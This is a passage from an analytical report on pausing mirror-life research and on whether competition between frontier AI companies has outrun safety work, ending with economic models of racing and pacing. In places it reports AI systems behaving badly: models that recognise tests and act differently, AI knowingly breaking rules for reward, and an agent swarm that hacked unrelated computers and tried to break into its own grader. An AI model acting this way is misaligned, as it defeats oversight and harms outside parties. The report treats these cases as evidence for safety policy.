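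*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's central committee on biological safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on limits well before anyone could build a mirror organism.

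Funders have taken different positions on mirror-life research. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy published a statement explaining why it would not fund research towards mirror organisms. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* requires researchers to assess the dangers of mirror life and other risky research, but does not rule out funding it. Britain's public research funder did no more than add mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Ireland reports that in February 2026 no major scientific body had yet declared a moratorium, even on work aimed directly at mirror life.

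### An easier halt to start and a harder one to keep

Cuéllar and colleagues think restraint should be easier with mirror life than it was with nuclear weapons, because nobody has built a mirror bacterium and it would have few uses. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without one. The researchers who stopped were also far from making one. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria sooner than the usual forecast of at least ten years. The American grants of 2019 came to less than 1 per cent of the lower figure. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) still puts the possible creation of mirror life ten to 30 years away.

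But the halt would have to last much longer than seven months, and it would be harder to maintain as mirror parts got cheaper and more laboratories could make them. Experiments also can't settle the question as clearly. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants for such work. But fully testing how a mirror bacterium would behave outdoors would require releasing one.

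Rivalry between countries could also start a race where none exists. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advises the United States to work with China from the beginning, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Companies could add to the pressure. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the synthetic biologist John Glass imagines a drug company that one day promises completely safe mirror life.

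The main dispute for now is where to stop. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs easier to produce. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, wants the limit set well short of a living bacterium, so that a small violation would not be a disaster. He also runs a company that works on mirror proteins, so a rule that protects useful molecules would suit him. That doesn't make him wrong, but Cuéllar and colleagues have good reason to want non-scientists to help set the limit.

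## Frontier AI: has competition outrun safety work?

The biologists of 1974 stopped before there was an industry to object, but frontier AI companies already have customers, investors and rivals. The claim that competition has outrun safety work at these companies has three parts: their models are improving unusually fast, safety work is not keeping up, and rivalry is part of the reason. The evidence of fast improvement is good, although much of it is secret. The evidence that safety work lags is fairly good, and the evidence on rivalry is mixed.

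### How fast the models are improving

In August 2026 Anthropic let staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, look through internal data and interview employees to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much AI itself had contributed to any speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on this. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

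METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a program or another model can grade the result. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The answer varies with the method:

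| Calculation | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Lowest and highest results from other methods | 1.1 and 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the progress since then look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Some acceleration is therefore likely, and a doubling is roughly the middle of a wide range.

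METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, its pace without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times that level.

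Outsiders cannot check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be sincere, since publishing methods for faster AI research would help every developer speed up. The redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and under either explanation competition is already limiting what the public can learn about the pace of AI development.

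### What a doubling would imply

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The argument starts from two sources of a model's ability, the computing power used to train it and better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. These multiply each other, so their growth rates add. If methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for total growth to double while computing power kept growing at the same rate. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

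Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

That figure is sensitive to Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Under that assumption, labour would have to speed up about sixfold for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour counted for 70 per cent instead of half, the required speed-up would be less than fourfold, and if it counted for 30 per cent, about 21-fold. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, but such reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing problems that included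 the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

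Much of the doubt concerns tasks that are hard to grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's regular tests to longer and more open-ended work. The models kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

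That weakness may slow the automation of research, which would give safety work more time. But it could also widen the safety gap. A company can check automatically whether a new training method raises a test score, but deciding whether a test would reveal a dangerous motive takes judgement. If AI helps mainly with work that a computer can grade, it will probably speed up capability research more than safety research.

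### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) describes as voluntary. One of its thresholds concerns automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. For the second, it must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

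On 10 November 2026, in a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. In a safety report published a day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the safety report covers a single model, while the investor document concerns where the research is heading.

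The November statement is therefore a forecast, and outsiders have little to judge it by because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Still, it makes sense for a threshold to include expectations, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already done.

The argument over Anthropic's August risk report shows why the wording matters. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic estimated it at just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too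 small to measure, but readers of the public version could easily have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra thinks models had crossed the threshold by early November.

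Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record all critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. These precautions are worthwhile, but none requires the company to slow down.

### What developers cannot yet do

In the first version of its documents for investors, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. It also warned that as AI does more of the research, some processes could become hard for any group of people to understand and control. Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about what might happen is weak evidence. Anthropic's admission that it had already missed an acceleration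 is much stronger evidence.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report supports the same conclusion. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case that the risk from automated research was low, though it did not conclude that the models were dangerous. Anthropic had overlooked, for example, the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

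In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model gets a reward for a good result, but developers often can't tell why the model did what it did. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. They cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward.

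Tests may miss such behaviour, because frontier models can often recognise tests and sometimes act differently when they do. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence of this, including OpenAI's own safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it still has some value, since a model could recognise a test and behave honestly anyway.

No index of safety is comparable to the one METR used for ability, so nobody can show with numbers that the safety gap is growing. But developers and their evaluators have published enough to show that it exists. A faster pace makes the gap more likely to widen, because researchers have less time to study each model before the next one replaces it.

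### Has competition made companies less careful?

The earliest good evidence is from 2023, when Microsoft and Google were rushing to answer the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The *New York Times* reported that April on an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. His reason was that the first company to introduce a product often wins in the long run. The email is direct evidence that competition influenced at least one executive's thinking. The newspaper also reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of the company's chatbot because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released it as an experiment, but the role of competition in that decision is an inference from the timing.

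In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed the main safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. This is fairly direct evidence that competition influenced the launch, but it comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances.

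The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's testers, who had once had months to examine a model, now had days. The paper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said it had taken two months to find some of its dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for known dangers, which a program can check for quickly, but less reassuring for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because people need time to find them.

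Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later, although it had promised in 2023 to publish such reports for important new models. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model internally. A Google manager told TechCrunch that the company was releasing models more often to keep up with the industry, which confirms that competition affected the pace. Competition may also have delayed the report, but that is an inference, and the delay may have done no harm if the tests were sound.

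Competitive pressure is most visible in the companies' written policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. The clause shows that OpenAI expected rivals' conduct to affect its own, but not that it ever relaxed a safeguard for that reason.

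Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause training on its own if its models outran its safety measures. The promise dated from the first version of its policy, in 2023. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

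Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same reasoning in the company's first document for investors. In his reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails and to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The document is meant to attract investors, so it may exaggerate how determined the company is to compete, but it is harder to dismiss than gossip from disgruntled staff because it is the company's own statement.

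These cases suggest that competition has probably shortened some tests and weakened some promises. They are much weaker evidence of harm, because nobody knows what the missing weeks of testing would have found. A company without rivals might also have hurried, as the makers of leaded petrol did when they had few competitors. Journalists also look for rushed launches and have little reason to write about launches that weren't rushed.

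### What 272 experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from around the world to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's, and can then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated how severe each risk in their own field would be over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

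Competition between developers or countries tied with dangerous AI capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures, with a margin of error from 12 to about 22 per cent. The estimate fell to 7 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective measures. This was one of the largest falls among the risks, which suggests that the experts consider the problem fairly manageable. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a higher starting estimate also has more room to fall.

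The study defined catastrophe broadly, to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to society, so the 16.6 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. The description given to the experts also stated that an AI race increases the risk of companies releasing unsafe systems, so they were judging how bad the effects of competition would be rather than whether it has any. The study is good evidence that many specialists worry about competition, but it can't confirm that competition makes AI less safe.

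When all the experts chose the three risks that personally worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent, and competition was not among the top five. One possible reason is that competition does most of its damage by making other risks worse. Someone who fears a cyberattack may name the attack but not the rush to compete that made it possible.

### Different companies under the same pressure

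AI companies competing with the same rivals have not been equally careful, so their managers evidently have some choice about how careful to be. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it released the model in February 2025, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later without one. In results from the auditing system Petri, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became better aligned during 2025, but xAI's did not.

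Anthropic has also let in outside evaluators who may embarrass it. METR's staff were already working there in September 2026, when Amodei called for leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Chan and Huamani report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz interprets embedded evaluators as the only part of Anthropic's proposals for a slower pace that the company will adopt without waiting for the rest of the industry.

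This arrangement is better than the one under which General Motors paid for the government's research on leaded petrol and its partners gained the right to approve the results. METR takes no payment, has published sharp criticism of Anthropic and is allowed to disclose when a redaction affects its conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to redact any information in the November assessment that was not already public, and it redacted most of the best evidence. METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. An outside evaluator also has no power to stop a company that is moving too fast, although it can tell the public.

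Companies also spend money on safety, but comparable figures are harder to find than promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team doing the work had never received anything like that share. Even a company with ample cash can be under pressure to hurry. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. However, it had also committed to about $800 billion of computing power, and a company with bills on that scale needs its sales to keep growing.

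The differences between companies suggest that developers can be careful despite competition. They are less reassuring about the overall danger, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster that affects everyone, and the careful companies cannot make the others follow them. Competition seems to have held back safety work without preventing it.

### Is there a race between the United States and China?

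American companies and politicians often justify the pace of AI development by pointing to China. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that there is little evidence of a race with China. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government fears falling behind.

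The United States has not always behaved like a country in a race either. Rendall and colleagues mention that it loosened its controls on exports of powerful chips and allowed the American company Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is modest evidence, since a government may want to win a race and also let its companies make money. The evidence about China is also limited, because public statements would not reveal a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues accept that China could still decide to race, and think American talk of a race makes that more likely.

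They also describe three risks of a real race. The United States might lose it. Fear of a sudden shift in power could lead to war, particularly if one country saw that the other's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. The winner might also be unable to control what it had built. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials who dread defeat might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control.

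Others think that an American lead is the safer course. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would give it time to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. It could then set up an international safety system from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make itself permanent. That October, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei made a related case for a coalition of democracies with a clear advantage in AI.

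Rendall and colleagues share the fear of permanent dictatorship, but reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. They doubt that China would do nothing while the United States gained a decisive advantage. The plan also works only if the American government wants to use its lead for safety work. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

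Another difficulty with Aschenbrenner's argument is that no single person or organisation holds the lead. In every case of hurried testing where there is evidence of who the rival was, it was another American company. If OpenAI stopped for three months to work on alignment, it would first lose ground to Anthropic and Google, however far behind China was. American companies could use a national lead for safety work only if they all slowed down together, through an agreement or a law.

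Aschenbrenner is right that a lead has value if China is really racing. The United States would then have to judge how much time it could safely give up, and a mistake could be serious. If Rendall and colleagues are right, it could give up a good deal of time at little risk. Wrongly assuming that China is racing could also lead it to start, because China can read what American officials and executives say about winning. The American bomb project during the Second World War was secret, so it did not provoke Germany in this way, and Germany dropped its own attempt to build a bomb.

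## The attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economics paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange because it suggests that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do.

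### A staff statement and two pauses

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website listed 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By mid-September there were 1,386.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then outrun anyone's understanding or control of it. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

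The signatories asked for a way to slow frontier AI but did not ask for a slowdown. They specified no pace of development and promised nothing on their employers' behalf, and even someone who expected that slowing down would never be necessary could have signed. That probably helps to explain why so many people from rival companies agreed on the wording. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

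Three weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described the changes it had made by November. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before its staff can use it, and again before release.

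The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a short time and remain a leader. But eleven days is short compared with the seven months for which biologists put off experiments in 1974, and OpenAI paused to deal with a failure of its own containment, which is easier to justify to investors than pausing until safety research catches up. On 29 September, in the middle of the second pause, it also launched a range of products for more independent AI, including a personal assistant. The *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

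### Amodei's call in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. One of the two reasons the essay gives for this change of mind is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

The other is the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the damage was slight. But he worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.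 The essay gives no calculation to support this forecast, so it is best read as an informed person's fear.

He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
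3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He does not use it to mean halting training.

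He also explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show far more of what can go wrong, and he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument about when time is most useful is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that spent the intervening years building the models.

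Two days after the essay appeared, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies, including Altman and Elon Musk, had joined the call. Hassabis also backed it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of the main American AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump also signed an order that day requiring the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

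The one-page accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among them, and Basu adds outside evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, makes clear that it is not legally binding. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

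The signatories did not promise to slow down. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done.

### November's proposals and the bills in Congress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to an outline for a law. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people in control), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

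If a company produces a much stronger model every six months and does no work on its successor during the wait, the wait would cut its pace to between two-thirds and three-quarters of the original. If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, Anthropic would still be moving faster than it did before AI sped it up. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older models during the wait.

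Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, and none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

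| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

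Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with speed, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the pace that worries Amodei. Such a law has better prospects now that Democrats have won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, but Trump would still have to sign it.

### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. His tone had softened by early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that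 end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The administration therefore accepts that AI carries some risk, but it has shown little sign of wanting to slow AI development.

China made its own statements on AI safety that autumn, though not in direct answer to Amodei. On 3 November its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay makes it harder to argue that nobody in Beijing would listen to an offer to slow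 down, though it is not itself such an offer. In September the White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this but still wanted to keep American export controls.

### Do the leaders want to protect their lead?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. The writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

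The objection is stronger for some measures than for others. Audits and risk assessments cost small companies more in proportion to their sales, so they could keep newcomers out unless the rules apply only to the most capable models. A compulsory wait would slow the leaders most, because they have the strongest models, and would give their competitors time to catch up. A common limit on the speed of development could instead preserve the current ranking. Amodei himself says a benefit of coordination is that companies would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

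A rule can be good even if its supporters have selfish motives. Some steamboat owners pushed for engineers to be licensed, perhaps partly to stop rivals undercutting them, and the law that introduced licensing still seems to have prevented many explosions. But Karpf's question about who should set the pace is fair, and it is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the details of the rules.

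### When two rivals will stop by themselves

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop their technologies at the same steady speed until each stops for good. Let *t* be the number of years of development a technology has had. A firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. The disaster rate, *λ*(*t*), is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes while the more advanced firm is at *t* and still developing. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. The danger comes only from further development, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

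Let *G*(*t*) be the proportional gain from going further, meaning the yearly rate at which a firm would add to its profits if it continued while its equally advanced rival stood still. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the first point at which *G*(*t*) is no greater than *λ*(*t*). Beyond that point, a firm would rather stop than continue alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too, so it doesn't fall behind. Before that point, a firm that stops alone may give its rival a lead worth having.

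Suppose that a year of development adds 20 per cent to a firm's profits and takes 10 per cent from its rival's, and that the disaster rate starts at 5 per cent a year and doubles every year. If the firms can see each other clearly, both stop after two years, when the disaster rate reaches 20 per cent. By then, the chance that a disaster has already happened is about 19 per cent. Both firms would prefer a binding agreement to stop after one year, when the disaster rate reaches their joint gain of 10 per cent and the chance that a disaster has already happened is about 7 per cent.

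Competition only partly explains how far firms take development, because a firm without a serious rival would also take some risk. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 years of development, while two rivals can continue for up to 3.5 years.

When news travels slowly, the first firm to stop falls behind its rival while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, endless racing becomes a stable outcome, and disaster is eventually certain. In the paper's example, the disaster rate is 1, so disaster would strike after a year on average. A year of development adds 50 per cent to a firm's profits and takes 25 per cent from its rival's, and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, endless racing is stable only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, because surviving is worth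 so much more than racing that even a small chance of the news arriving in time is enough to make stopping worthwhile. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the threshold is seven years.

Distrust is a bigger problem in this model. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that will never stop. With the disaster rate at 1 and an average delay of two years, every stable outcome is a race to disaster if each firm gives the other less than about a 9 per cent chance of being willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping together and racing forever are both stable. Above 17 per cent, racing forever becomes steadily less likely, and at 50 per cent the chance that two willing firms never stop is under 5 per cent. Stopping therefore requires little trust in this case, but at a disaster rate of 0.6 the formulas put the required level at 38 per cent, so a less dangerous technology takes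 more trust to stop.

Faster detection can even do harm when the firms trust each other very little. If each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, they can still stop together when news that the other has stopped takes more than about 28 months to arrive. With quicker news, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Going first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

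### When they will slow down instead

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. AI poses no danger while the most advanced system is level with safety knowledge or behind it. Once AI is ahead, disaster strikes at a yearly rate *λ*, and the danger lasts, even during a pause, until safety knowledge catches up. In the simplest version *λ* is constant, but the paper also covers the case where it grows with the gap. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, so that AI stays level with safety knowledge.

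Whether pacing will last also depends on how racing affects profits. A year of racing raises a firm's own profits by a proportion *α* and lowers its rival's by a proportion *β*. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable, because two firms that race together gain more than they lose from the danger. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing is stable, because a firm in front would rather hold back for a while than take the risk, even if its rival never slows. If *λ* is between these two values, either racing or pacing can last, much as in the middle zone of the earlier game of two developers, where each does best by matching the other.

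In the middle zone, each firm paces as long as the other does, because if either races, the other will race for good. This threat works less well if capabilities are hidden, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival finds out and keeps it afterwards. The following figures apply the paper's formulas to invented inputs: *α* is 30 per cent, *β* is 20 per cent, *g* is one half, and firms discount future profits at 12 per cent a year.

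| Disaster rate (*λ*) | What is stable if capabilities are visible | Longest period of secrecy that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Racing only | None |
| 5.2% | Racing or pacing | About 3 months |
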